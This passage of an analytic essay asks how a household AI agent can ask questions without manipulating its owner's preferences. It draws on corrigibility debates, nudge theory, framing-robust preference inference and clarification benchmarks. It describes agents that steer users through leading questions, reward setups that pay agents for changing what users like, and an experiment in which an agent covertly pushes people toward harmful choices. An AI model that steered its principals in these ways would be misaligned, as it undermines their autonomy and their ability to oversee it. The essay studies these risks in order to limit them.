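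He considers comparing what the agent leads a person to want with what that person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions, which is one way to define Armstrong's idealised outcome. He thinks this is worth exploring, but isn't sure that reflection would lead to a definite result, or that an agent following it would accept correction now. He also considers letting AI systems learn from people's judgements about which conversations are acceptable, but worries that an agent could gradually change those judgements.

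Several readers thought he was too pessimistic. One argued that any general intelligence has to break problems into parts, and that the processes working on those parts mustn't overwrite one another's goals, so there should be some natural form of non-manipulation for AI to discover. The reader admitted not having shown what that form is. Others said that people can judge case by case, and that some cases are clear because the person has agreed to the influence, as with therapy or coaching. Someone replied that a fair number of people who agree to coaching later feel their coach manipulated them.

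Byrnes wants a definition that would hold for an agent far more intelligent than people, and his doubts are strongest in that case. A rough definition might be enough for a household agent. Prince can recognise the secret drug as manipulation and the warning about paint fumes as advice without a theory of free will.

### When Prince has no settled taste

Suppose Prince has no idea how he wants his living room to look, and he could come to like any of several quite different designs.

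Under a ban on methods, Cora may not lie to Prince, shame him or wear him down, but she may show him almost any honest set of pictures. She breaks no rule if she happens to show him six pale rooms and one dark one. The valet's solution was to choose a representative selection, but there are countless ways to decorate a room, and Cora can't tell which features her selection should represent until Prince knows what he cares about.

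Under a ban on bad motives, Cora may favour pale rooms because she has noticed that Prince opens the curtains whenever he comes in, but not because they are easier to dust. Following Shah, she should tell him that she could start from colour, comfort or how he uses the room, and that each would probably lead him to a different choice. She should then ask how he'd like to proceed. This is the most practical advice she gets from the three approaches. If he tells her to choose, though, her habits will determine the choice, as Dai predicted.

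If we define manipulation by outcome, what she should do depends on the comparison. If the standard is what Prince would want after long reflection, and reflection could lead him to any of several rooms, she can only keep him within that range. If the standard is Harms's, she should avoid guessing, help Prince express himself, and start with changes he can easily reverse, such as moving the furniture before anyone buys paint. But if he would never have developed a taste without her, any taste he acquires with her help counts against her.

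Harms's formula has a loophole if Prince would have developed a preference anyway. Suppose that without Cora's influence he would have been equally likely to end up preferring pale rooms or dark ones. Cora could toss a coin to choose a colour, then use all her skill to talk him into it. The probability of each preference would be the same as if she had done nothing, so the similarity would be a perfect 1. This resembles the robot that set its own switch at random instead of waiting for its owner. It's also a version of Armstrong's random walk, since Cora has no preference about where Prince ends up, but he has no say in it either.

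## Whether any way of asking can be neutral

The word "neutral" has at least five meanings in arguments about how to ask, and a question can be neutral in some of them but not others. If Cora tosses a coin to choose a colour for Prince's living room, she is neutral in one sense, but few people would call it neutral if she then talked him into the result.

### Five meanings of "neutral"

In the strictest sense, a question is neutral if it has no effect on what the person wants. Cora can ask neutrally in this sense when Prince already has a firm view. He hates shoes in the hallway, for example, and will go on hating them however she asks. When he has no view, any question that leads him to form one fails the test. The test also ignores whether an effect is good or bad. Telling Prince that his paint will smell for a week fails because it changes which paint he wants, while a question he forgets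 at once passes.

In a looser sense, a way of asking is neutral if its effect on what Prince wants matches a baseline, such as what he would have come to want if Cora had done nothing or had asked a default question. Cora can always meet this standard by doing what the baseline describes, but the baseline may itself be slanted. If the comparison covers only probabilities, the coin toss also meets the standard.

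"Neutral" can also mean that the agent doesn't push the answer in any direction on average, which is roughly what unriggability requires. Suppose Cora's designers make her toss a coin to choose between her leading question about the mess, which gets "tidy" 80% of the time, and her even-handed one, which gets it 40% of the time. She can no longer favour the job she does best, because the chance of "tidy" is now 60% whatever she would like. But Prince hears only one question, and if it's the leading one, it doesn't help him that she might have asked the other. The 60% also depends on which two questions the designers chose.

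Some people would call a question neutral if the person would give the same answer under every frame. This standard describes Prince's answer more than Cora's question, and some of his answers meet it. But nobody can try every frame, and a mistake he makes under all of them would go unnoticed. If his answers differ, the standard doesn't settle which one to follow.

The remaining meaning is procedural: Cora's question is neutral if she asks it in a way Prince approved beforehand, for instance by always naming at least two options and saying which she would find easier. The question may still influence him. An agent can set out to meet this standard and know that it has done so, which isn't true of most of the others. But the standard's worth depends on how Cora got Prince's approval and how well he understood what he was approving.

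### Why presentation is unavoidable

The best-known argument that nobody can reliably meet the strictest standard comes from law and economics. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) describes a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could put first the dishes she thinks would make them best off, choose the order at random, try to make them as obese as possible, or give them what they would choose on their own.

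People who dislike paternalism will prefer the last policy. But the food has to be in some order, and if the order largely determines what people take, there may be no fact about what they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler think that competition limits what a director can do, since customers are unlikely to come back for healthy food that tastes terrible. But she still has plenty of freedom where customers have no settled preferences.

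Cora can't stay neutral by making people decide for themselves, either. Some people don't want to choose, as Sunstein and Thaler point out, so forcing them to choose overrides a preference too. Prince may have told Cora to make the house look nice because he didn't want to think about it. If she answers, "I won't suggest anything, you decide," she is refusing part of what he asked for.

From this they conclude that whoever arranges a choice should try to steer people towards what is good for them, while leaving them free to choose something else. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in 2010 that this doesn't follow, because even if something will always influence people, it still matters whether somebody planned the influence. Pedersen (2022), in *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People’s Choices*, quotes their claim that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes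 the will of one agent on another", even if unplanned influences would have swayed the person just as strongly.

Hausman and Welch also argue that such steering isn't mild just because it blocks no options. In *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, Collins quotes their comparison between a driver required by law to wear a seat belt and a man who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver resents the law but still chooses to obey it, while the man makes no comparable choice because the message weakened his control over his own judgement.

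Later writers disagree about how far this objection goes. Pedersen defends intentional shaping against it. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* discusses a political version, in which a government that can nudge people on a large scale holds power over citizens that they can't control. A company that wrote the standard questions for a million household agents would hold similar power over their owners, even if each owner could ignore any one question.

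In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer analyses nudges as features of a situation that trigger a person's readiness to decide by some rule of thumb. Deciding this way can be compatible with reasoning well, but the nudge's designer may still exploit it. For example, Prince might look hardest at the first picture because he assumes Cora puts the best one first. That's sensible if she does, but it leaves him open to exploitation if she starts with the room that is easiest to dust.

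Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, criticizes the standard for steering people well in Thaler and Sunstein's book *Nudge*. Thaler and Sunstein judge choices by people's own "purified" preferences, roughly what they would prefer if they reasoned without error. Hausman thinks this conflicts with the finding that people have no stable ranking of their options. If Prince has no underlying ranking of living rooms, correcting his mistakes won't reveal one.

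Sunstein and Thaler seem right that an agent can't promise to have no effect, and Hausman and Welch seem right that this doesn't entitle it to aim at one. But the distinction between having an effect and aiming at one gives less guidance once the agent knows what each presentation will do. If a cafeteria director has noticed that the first dishes sell best and leaves the cakes at the front, the extra cake sales are hardly accidental.

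### When the agent can foresee every outcome

Armstrong took up this difficulty in two short pieces in 2018. Yudkowsky had responded to Armstrong's case of the valet who teaches his employer about charity by saying that an agent may sometimes have no corrigible action available, and can then say so. Armstrong accepted that this met his objection. But he found it hard to see how a powerful agent could remain corrigible and still do anything, since its actions affect people in many ways and inevitably manipulate them.

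Two weeks later Armstrong described a case in which saying so doesn't help. The case is based on Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. In Armstrong's version, Petrov has already decided not to report the possible attack when his AI asks whether he needs advice. He requests documentation about how detection computers malfunction. In the few minutes available, the AI can start him on one of two introductory texts, A or B. If he reads A, he will warn his superiors and perhaps set off a nuclear war, but if he reads B, he won't. If the AI says that it can't answer, he will also warn them, because the conversation has disrupted his thinking. The AI can predict all of these outcomes, and also that he would not have warned them if it had kept quiet from the start.

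Which text leaves his decision unchanged depends on when the baseline begins. Text B leaves it unchanged compared with never having spoken to him, while text A leaves it unchanged compared with falling silent after his request, which would presumably unsettle him as much as a refusal. So using the inaction baseline of Carroll and colleagues could lead to the opposite choice of text from using the shorter comparison that Harms prefers.

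One commenter argued that the AI should pick a text the way Petrov would. Petrov cares whether a text is accurate, gets to the point, and engages his sympathies in a way he would endorse, so the AI should judge texts by those features. It should ignore which conclusion a text will lead him to, because Petrov can't choose on that basis himself. If he could, he wouldn't need to read the text. On this view, Petrov prefers "whichever option I'd pick after thinking for a while" to both warning his superiors and staying silent.

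Armstrong answered that people's preferences about how to think are no more consistent than their other preferences, and probably less so, so the AI would have to choose among them and impose its choice on Petrov. He added that if nobody looks at the conclusion, it might drift at random or follow some pressure hidden in the definition of good deliberation. The commenter didn't accept this as a description of thinking, and replied that people working on a problem without knowing the answer try hard to get it right, but don't pick an answer and work backwards from it.

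Another commenter thought the problem was that the AI could predict how Petrov would respond. If it couldn't, it would give him the more informative text, and nobody would say it had made his decision for him. The commenter concluded that the AI should choose a text without using the prediction. Other readers suggested that the AI work out what Petrov would have said about such a case on a calm day, or tell him that the available texts are inconclusive, which is more informative than a bare refusal.

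Choosing by features is good advice when the features differ. If only text A is accurate, the AI has a reason to hand it over that is unrelated to steering Petrov. Armstrong's objection is strongest when both texts are equally good by every standard Petrov holds, and something like the AI's habits determines which one it picks. That may be tolerable for one officer, since chance would also play a part if he took a manual off the shelf himself. It would be more worrying if the same AI advised every officer on duty, because its habits would push them all the same way.

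Ignoring predictions altogether also has a drawback. Cora can tell that her question about the mess is leading only because she can predict that it doubles the chance of "tidy". She needs such predictions to notice how much her wording matters, even if she shouldn't use them to get the answer she likes. This is close to Armstrong's conclusion. The one version of corrigibility that made sense to him has the agent explicitly consider what people's preferences will become and try to minimise the rigging of that process.

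### What answers still show when wording matters

Even if no single wording is neutral, comparing several can reveal part of what people want. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) developed a way to do this for economists who must judge policies by people's inconsistent choices. They first separate the options from the conditions of choice, which include frames. One test is whether a feature would stay the same if somebody else chose for the person. Green paint is green whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The order in which Prince saw the pictures is a condition of choice because it belongs to his act of choosing.

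They then define a relation, P*, between options:

x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any condition that counts

Suppose Prince would pay up to £400 for a sofa if Cora first mentioned a cheap one, and up to £600 if she first mentioned an expensive one. At £300 he would buy it in both cases, so buying is better for him. At £700 he would refuse in both cases, so not buying is better. At £500 his choice depends on which one she mentioned, so the relation ranks neither option above the other.

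Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never runs in a circle, with x above y, y above z and z above x. They also prove that no other rule can settle more comparisons without sometimes overruling what a person chose. Where choices conflict, they accept the ambiguity. In one of their examples, somebody picks strawberry jam when it is offered with any one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. One could argue that strawberry is best for him or that taking nothing is, and their method leaves both possibilities open. Prince might do the same with pictures of living rooms.

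Considering more ways of asking can only leave more comparisons unsettled, so someone who counted every conceivable one might learn almost nothing. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow analysts to set aside a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. In their example, a man chooses one thing when he hears the options described and another when part of the description is written. If the room was dark, the second choice is a poor guide to his preferences because he may not have been able to read the written part.

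This gives Cora a possible reason to disregard an answer to "Shall I get rid of all this mess for you?" The question doesn't mention renovation, and Prince may not have realised she could do it. But she would need evidence of the misunderstanding, such as his surprise when he finds out, because otherwise she could disregard any answer she found inconvenient.

### Two wordings and many principals

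To use P* directly, one has to know what the same person would choose under each frame, and observers usually see each person choose only once. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much one can infer about a group in that situation. Suppose the company that makes household agents tries Cora's two wordings on a large number of principals. Of those who hear the leading question, 80% say "tidy". Of those who hear the even-handed one, 40% do. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

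- What each person wants doesn't depend on the wording.
- The company assigns the wordings at random, or at least in a way that has nothing to do with how people would answer.
- People who would give the same answer to both questions want what they say they want.
- Nobody moves against the frame, which means that nobody would say "tidy" to the even-handed question but "renovate" to the leading one.

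By the last assumption, the 20% who say "renovate" to the leading question would also have said it to the even-handed one, and the 40% who say "tidy" to the even-handed question would also have said it to the leading one. The remaining 40% would answer differently depending on the wording.

| Answer to the leading question | Answer to the even-handed question | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy | Tidy | 40% |
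| Renovate | Renovate | 20% |
| Tidy | Renovate | 40% |

Among the 60% who answer consistently, two in three want tidying. If the others have no preference worth counting, as Goldin and Reck say some people might think, the final result is two thirds. Choosing the wording at random for each person would instead give 60% for "tidy", because the people whose answers depend on the wording would split evenly and pull the total towards a half. Goldin and Reck point out that this difference could change the outcome of a referendum that needs more than a simple majority. With a threshold of 65%, tidying would pass among consistent voters and fail under random wording.

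If everybody has a preference, the share who want tidying could be anywhere from 40% to 80%, depending on what the last group want. The range is wider still if some people move against the frame, perhaps because they dislike the word "mess". Up to 20% could be like this, in which case only 20% would consistently want tidying, nobody would consistently want renovation, and the true share could be anything from 20% to 100%. Most people might even prefer renovation when most choose tidying under both wordings. For example, if the two questions had produced 80% and 60% for "tidy", as few as 40% might want it.

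Goldin and Reck also look for ways to estimate what the last group want. One is to assume that they want the same things as consistent people of the same age, education and so on. Another is to change how easily people are swayed without changing what they want, for instance by having some of them memorise a ten-digit number before they answer. Researchers can then see what the people who become consistent choose. The simplest assumption, that easily swayed people want the same things as everyone else, looks unsafe, because in Goldin and Reck's data on workplace pensions, employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they wanted to enrol.

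All these methods are meant to recover a preference that the frame has hidden. If Prince has never thought about renovating and would form his view as he answered, the first assumption fails, because what he wants does depend on the wording, and a better estimate can't recover a preference he didn't have. The third assumption can fail as well. Both of Cora's questions might lead Prince to think about this weekend and forget that he'll live in the house for another ten years. He could then answer "tidy" to both and still be mistaken about what he wants. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method can't detect a bias that is present under every frame.

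### What the figures mean for Prince

The percentages describe a group, so they don't show which kind of person Prince is. If Cora has no other information about him and the four assumptions hold, his answer gives her these chances that he would have said the same to her other question:

| Question Cora asks | Prince's answer | Chance of the same answer to the other question |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | Tidy | 1/2 |
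| Leading | Renovate | Certain |
| Even-handed | Tidy | Certain |
| Even-handed | Renovate | 1/3 |

An answer is most informative when it goes against the one the wording encourages. If Prince hears "Shall I get rid of all this mess for you?" and still asks for renovation, Cora can be confident that her wording didn't give him the idea. The last row is more surprising because the question sounds fair, yet two thirds of the people who answer "renovate" would have said "tidy" to the leading question. Because the method treats both wordings alike, it can't show that the even-handed question is the more accurate guide. Anyone who thinks it is needs another reason, such as evidence that people misunderstand the leading question.

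Cora might try to settle the matter by asking Prince both questions. But he'll remember the first when he hears the second, and may repeat himself to seem consistent or change his mind because she has asked again. Goldin and Reck note that the order in which people meet different frames may affect what they choose. If he gives two different answers, she at least knows his answer isn't firm. If he gives the same answer twice, she can't be sure he would have given it if she had asked the other question first.

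### Asking how to ask

If Prince's answer does depend on the wording, Cora can get his approval beforehand by asking how he would like her to ask. But she has to word that question too. "Shall I keep it quick, or go through everything?" may lead him to choose a different method from "Shall I just guess, or would you like a proper say?"

Bernheim and Rangel consider whether, when two of a person's choices conflict, having the person choose between them could settle which should count. They object that this is just another choice, made under its own conditions. Unless somebody decides that it overrides the others, adding it to the evidence can't resolve the conflict and may create new ones. One could ask the person whether it should override the others, but that question raises the same problem, and there is "no logical stopping point". The answers to these successive questions might also contradict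 one another indefinitely.

Approval in advance has a further bias that more asking in advance can't remove. Suppose that on Thursday Prince wants Cora to question him closely before he drinks on Friday, but on Friday he wants her to leave him alone. If she asks him on Wednesday which of these wishes should count, he'll answer at a distance from the temptation, just as he does on Thursday. Bernheim and Rangel use a similar case to argue that such an answer can't show whether the distant view or the immediate one is the better guide. Some people would trust what Prince says on Thursday because he is calm then, while others would say that he knows what he is giving up only on Friday.

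Going up a level can still reduce Cora's influence. Suppose the way she asks Prince about styles of question can make him 25 percentage points more likely to pick the leading style. That style makes "tidy" 40 points more likely than the even-handed style does. If a style has the same effect however he came to pick it, her wording changes the chance of "tidy" by only 0.25 × 40 = 10 points. If he also chose how she asks about styles, and she could sway that choice by 25 points, the effect would fall to 2.5 points.

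The reduction is small if he is easy to sway about methods. If she can sway him by 90 points there instead of 25, going one step up only reduces her influence from 40 points to 36. He may well be that easy to sway if, as Armstrong and Dai suspect, people's wishes about such things are often vague. So asking about the method helps most when Prince has firmer views about how he likes to make decisions than about living rooms. That's plausible if he knows he hates long lists, but much less so if he has never had a household agent before.

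In practice the regress can stop early. Prince may give the same reply however Cora phrases the question, such as to tell him the options and what each would cost. Or the methods he is choosing between may all lead to the same job, so it no longer matters which he picks. Most often, he'll run out of patience. Stopping then is reasonable, because more questions would take more of his time than they are worth, but his impatience doesn't make the last question neutral.

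Prince has also given Cora some guidance without being asked. He told her not to bother him so much, and later to be more wary of changing his values without his consent. Both remarks were responses to things she had done, and he may have been irritated. But she didn't choose the words or offer him a list of options, so his remarks are better evidence of how he wants her to treat him than his agreement to a procedure she proposed.

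## Choosing and wording questions to limit influence

An agent that could ask many different questions needs a way to choose one. Many recent methods pick the question that should leave the agent least uncertain. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The sum runs over the probabilities, p, of the things the person might want. If Cora thinks tidying and renovating equally likely, her entropy is 1 bit, and if she is certain, it is 0. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) uses this to define a question's *expected information gain*, which is how much the answer should reduce entropy on average:

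gain(q) = H(W) − Σ_a P(a | q) · H(W | a, q)

Here W is what Prince wants, q is the question, and a is an answer he might give.

Suppose the odds are even and Cora asks a fair question. Prince is distracted, so he names the wrong job one time in ten. Whichever job he names, she is then 90% sure of it. The entropy falls from 1 bit to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, so she gains about 0.53 bits from the question.

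Suppose she has a leading question that makes everyone who hears it want tidying and say so. The answer is always "tidy", so it gives her 0 bits about what Prince wanted beforehand. But her uncertainty about what he wants falls from 1 bit to 0. If she scores questions by how much her uncertainty falls, the leading question scores 1 bit and the other scores 0.53.

Measuring a question's value in reward instead of bits doesn't help. Suppose the job Prince wants is worth 10 and the other is worth nothing, so guessing is worth 5 on average.

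| | Fair question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty removed about what he wanted beforehand | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Uncertainty removed about what he wants afterwards | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |
| Improvement on guessing, by what he wanted beforehand | 4 | 0 |
| Improvement on guessing, by what he wants afterwards | 4 | 5 |

Cora's leading question removes the uncertainty as soon as she asks it, and Prince's reply adds nothing because she already knew what it would be. An agent that accounted for the effect of its own question before calculating the information gain would give the question 0 bits. The mistake comes from comparing uncertainty before the question with uncertainty after the answer. *CLAIM* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. It has several language models answer a request, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates their entropy. Then it adds a clarifying question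 and a simulated user's reply, and calculates the entropy again. It selects the question that reduces entropy most, but a reply expressing a preference the question created would reduce entropy as much as one expressing a preference the user already had.

A milder leading question is harder to detect. Cora's question about the mess gets "tidy" from everyone who wants tidying and from two-thirds of those who want renovation. If 40% want tidying, it yields 0.17 bits of information about what Prince originally wanted, compared with 0.97 for the even-handed question. But if the people it sways actually change their minds, either wording leaves her certain of what he now wants and removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty. The score then doesn't show that the leading question can change what he wants.

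So the target has to be what Prince wanted before the question, which the formula allows. In *BED-LLM*, Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) choose a series of questions by information gain about whatever variable the designers name. They report substantial improvements over prompting alone in 20 Questions and in inferring users' preferences.

Cora can't observe this variable. She hears what Prince says only after she has spoken, and she can't tell from his answer whether she uncovered a preference or caused it. She could ask what he wanted before she spoke, but that relies on his memory, and people in the choice blindness experiments often misremembered their own answers. She can look at evidence that predates the question, such as the rooms he photographed on holiday, but it may not cover the choice he faces now. Her starting probabilities may be wrong too. *Active Task Disambiguation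 with LLMs* notes that the true gain depends on a distribution the agent doesn't know, and that the model's own guesses may represent people's preferences badly. If Cora can think of twelve ways to tidy and one way to redecorate, questions about tidying will look the most informative.

If Prince had no preference beforehand, she can't discover one by asking. She can still ask about things he has settled, such as his budget or how much disruption he'll put up with.

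### Training models to ask

Training a language model to ask good questions requires many conversations and a way to score them. Developers usually have a second language model play the user.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) started with very detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. The model they trained, Qwen3-8B, saw only the request. It could question a simulated user, who had the full description and was instructed to answer only what the model asked. The model then wrote its own description of the picture, and its reward was the share of the missing details it recovered.

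On new examples, with one question allowed per missing detail, training raised recovery from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the model had to write the description without asking questions, training made almost no difference (14.8% before and 13.6% after), so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

The researchers then tested the model with 76 people, who looked at a photograph, asked for a picture like it, and answered questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture instead of 4.9, and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534. Their final descriptions also moved about twice as far towards the reference description, though both movements were small (0.035 and 0.018 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1).

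This reward has the right target, because the missing details were fixed before the conversation began. An agent trained on users' approval can gain by changing what they like, as the chatbots trained on simulated ratings did. The model trained by M R and colleagues couldn't gain that way, but nothing in its training discouraged leading questions. If it asked, "The car is red, I suppose?", the simulated user would check the description and say that it was blue, so the model faced no penalty for asking a question that would sway a real person. The people in the study didn't test this well, because they could see the photograph throughout. M R and colleagues say that further experiments are needed with people whose preferences are uncertain or evolving.

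Simulated users can also teach a model bad habits. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards a model for questions that reduce uncertainty about a hidden goal. If the simulated user gives away the goal in reply to a vague question, the model learns to ask vague questions. The remedy is a strict simulated user who reveals information only when a question is specific and relevant. That makes sense for a customer who knows his order number, but it could be a poor lesson for Cora. "What would you like the house to be like?" is vague in this way, but it is also the question that suggests the least to Prince.

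Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced some of a simulated user's sentences with "[inaudible]" before they reached the agent. When the agent was told that replies might be incomplete, it asked five times as often after a lost sentence. Its success rate rose by 1.9 points if it was untrained and fell by 1.2 points if it had been trained. When the researchers replayed conversations from the point where a sentence was lost, one request at the right moment recovered far more than asking every time. They had more success when they trained the agent to write down what the task needed, what was missing and how it was filling the gap, and then compared how different attempts continued from the same situation. This raised the smaller model's success with hard-to-hear users from 72.0% to 76.8% on a set of booking tasks.

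The users in these experiments knew what they wanted and had already said it, so the results may not carry over to people who are still deciding. But they suggest that designers can reduce the number of questions, and so the chances to influence someone, without losing much.

A few recent projects let the user's preferences develop. *AcCoRD* (2026) is a benchmark of shopping and travel tasks that includes "triggered" preferences, which the simulated user forms only when the agent mentions something. For example, a runner may learn about carbon-fibre plates only when the agent mentions a shoe that has them, and then want them. The strongest of the five models tested, the now dated Claude Sonnet 4.5, met all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time. Triggered preferences were among the hardest, and prompting the models to think about gaps in their knowledge didn't help.

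*AcCoRD* comes closer to Prince's situation, but it fixes in advance which mention will trigger which preference, so the agent can't lead the runner to want something else. It also scores the agent on every preference in the scenario, including those that never formed. An agent that never mentioned plates and found a shoe the runner was happy with could lose marks for not satisfying a wish she didn't have, and by the same standard Cora should always bring up the wall.

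In *VitaBench 2.0* (2026), users' preferences drift over a long history, but the drift is scripted too. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes how easily simulation removes such changes. A real user asked for a house-hunting app for Kenya and came up with its name and technical requirements two messages later. The simulated version of this user gave the name, the software and the launch plan in its first answer to a question. An agent that trains on such users will learn to expect that people always have an answer ready.

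A more useful simulated user would have a record of what it would want if nobody asked, and would change its mind in response to suggestive wording. The agent would then lose reward for changing the user's preferences. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) implements part of this design, since one of its simulated users has an internal state that a language model updates after every exchange. But someone would have to decide how suggestible to make the user, and the agent would learn to be only as careful as that user required.

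### Wording the question

Designers can also restrict how an agent asks questions, however it was trained. Most of the evidence for such restrictions is indirect, because it comes from experiments on how influence happens rather than on how to reduce it.

The simplest way is to ask an open question before mentioning any options. "What would make the house look nice to you?" lets Prince supply the options, so Cora can't favour one by naming it. The question still steers him a little towards looks and away from comfort, but the word "look" was his own. Open questions take more effort to answer and sometimes fail, since people often need examples or an explanation first. They may not take longer, though. The model trained by M R and colleagues asked fewer yes-or-no questions and got answers about 17 words longer, yet people finished sooner. However, those people could read the answers off a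 photograph, which Prince can't do.

An open question also leaves a record of what Prince said before Cora suggested anything. He may still change his mind after seeing her suggestions. People often preferred an AI's version of their opinion even after writing their own. But if he says "somewhere I can read" on Monday and approves a white room with no lamp on Tuesday, she can show him both and ask what happened.

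If Prince gets stuck, Cora can offer several interpretations and describe the time and trouble each would involve: "I could tidy up, which I'd finish today. I could repaint, which would take four days and smell for a week. Or I could rearrange the furniture, and you'd have to help me with the piano." Prince can't answer this with a distracted "fine", as he could a single proposal. He also learns facts about things he already cares about, so if he changes his mind, he has a reason he can examine.

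Cora still chooses the list, and she can bias it by leaving out an option, such as doing nothing, or by mentioning the dust from one job but not from another. It helps if she discloses her own interest, for instance that tidying is the job she does best. Longer lists take longer to read and may put people off choosing, as when a shopper faced with thirty flavours of jam takes none. Because people check an agent's work less after answering its questions, she should repeat the fixed requirements when she presents her plan, so that he notices if the paint won't be dry by Friday.

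Shuffling the options takes almost no effort. If Cora always puts the pale room last, and people tend to pick the last picture, they will choose pale rooms more often than they should. If she shuffles the pictures, no style benefits on average over many choices or many households, though the room that happens to come last for Prince still has an advantage. Shuffling also lets a company compare the answers people gave under different orders and measure how much the order mattered. The drawback is losing an order that would have been helpful, such as cheapest first.

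### Spreading the decision over time

Cora can also take a reversible first step, such as moving the piles of books to the study for a few days. Prince then reacts to a real room instead of a description, and if he hates it, she can move the books back. This suits people who know what they like only when they see it. However, she may have to undo her work, and she can't try out changes to walls this way.

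Cora can put the room back as it was, but she may not be able to undo the procedure's effect on Prince's preferences. People come to value what they have chosen, and they tend to keep whatever is already in place, as the organ donation experiment suggests. After a week with a bare floor, he may prefer it just because it's there. Cora could agree to bring the books back on Sunday unless he asks her not to. That would shift the advantage to the old arrangement, which he at least made himself.

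Asking again later can catch an answer that depended on the moment. The best evidence is a study by Strandberg and colleagues, in which falsified records of people's own political answers lost about half their effect on their opinions within a week. If the effect of a leading question faded at the same rate, half of it would remain after a week and would look like Prince's own opinion. This is only a rough guide, because a falsified record influences people more than most questions do.

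Cora should word the second question differently, or Prince may just repeat himself. She should also leave the room unchanged in between, because living with her first guess may influence his answer. A week's delay is reasonable before knocking down a wall, but not before emptying the bins.

### Who decides how to ask, and who asks

Prince and Cora could agree beforehand on how many questions she should ask, whether she should start with options, and what she may decide herself. He would then choose the procedure when no particular answer was at stake. The way she raises the procedure can also sway him, which starts a regress, but it usually influences the final answer less than the way she raises the job itself.

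Such an agreement works only if the agent remembers it. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether personal agents remember how their users like to be dealt with. Its simulated users never state a preference. They react once to something the agent does, then return to the task, and the agent has to learn from that reaction. Prince reacts in the same way when he tells Cora to stop bothering him. Inferring his wishes from such remarks saves him a tedious conversation on the first day. But Cora then decides what he meant, and "stop bothering me" could mean fewer questions, shorter ones, or none at certain times of day.

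Another possibility is to have someone else ask. Cora prefers the leading question because she does the work afterwards and finds tidying easier. A separate agent rewarded only for finding out what Prince wanted would have no reason to favour tidying. The training by M R and colleagues comes close to this. Their model only asks questions and writes the description, a different system makes the picture, and the model's reward doesn't depend on which pictures are easy to make.

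This removes one motive, but the asker can still slant a question by accident, and if Cora briefs the asker, she may slant the briefing. The asker would also know less about the house. If Cora learned halfway through a job that the plaster was rotten, she would have to pass the question along and wait. Each extra step may lose information, which can make the job less likely to succeed. In one of Bao and colleagues' tests, masking about two fifths of a user's sentences cut an agent's success rate from 53.9% to 41.2%.

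I would use the quick procedures nearly always and the slow ones only when a mistake would be hard to undo. Asking an open question, or offering a short list of options in shuffled order with honestly stated drawbacks, adds perhaps a minute. Using a separate asker and waiting a week would make Cora useless for most of what Prince wants from her.

### What developers tell their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that, besides interpreting instructions, models now need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where the instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version arranges its guidance around five values, including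 human agency.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection of the Model Spec, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to work out what people intend and prefer.

An agent that uses context well can ask fewer questions, which gives it fewer chances to influence the principal. But it also relies more on its own records, which may include, as evidence of Prince's taste, a suggestion from Cora to which he only said "fine".

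The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) was fairly concrete about when to ask. It gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should work out which of its actions would go wrong if it had misread what the user wanted, and ask about them "as appropriate". This is a sensible test for Cora, since throwing out a crumpled sheet of notes depends on what "nice" means, while emptying the bins doesn't. But the test concerns whether to ask, and "as appropriate" doesn't specify how to word the question.

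OpenAI's earlier statements about influence were mainly about agendas. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". A rule like this forbids Cora to campaign for white walls, but it is less useful when she has no agenda and her choice of pictures will still decide the matter. The newer language about agency fits that case better, because an agent can strengthen somebody's ability to choose even when it can't avoid affecting the choice. For example, Cora could tell Prince that she could start from colour, comfort or how he uses the room.

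The new version may not change much in practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it philosophically and practically similar to the old one. His main new criticism is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the added examples, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. A principal who forms his taste during the conversation is a difficult case. The easy examples, in which a model either flatters a user or tells the truth, wouldn't help Cora choose which four rooms to show him.

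### Telling people that an agent is steering them

If an agent will influence people anyway, a designer can at least try to make the influence visible. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that does this during a conversation. They had 488 people ask an AI agent for advice on a topic such as managing money. The agent had instructions to push them towards something harmful, such as risky investments, without revealing that it had an agenda.

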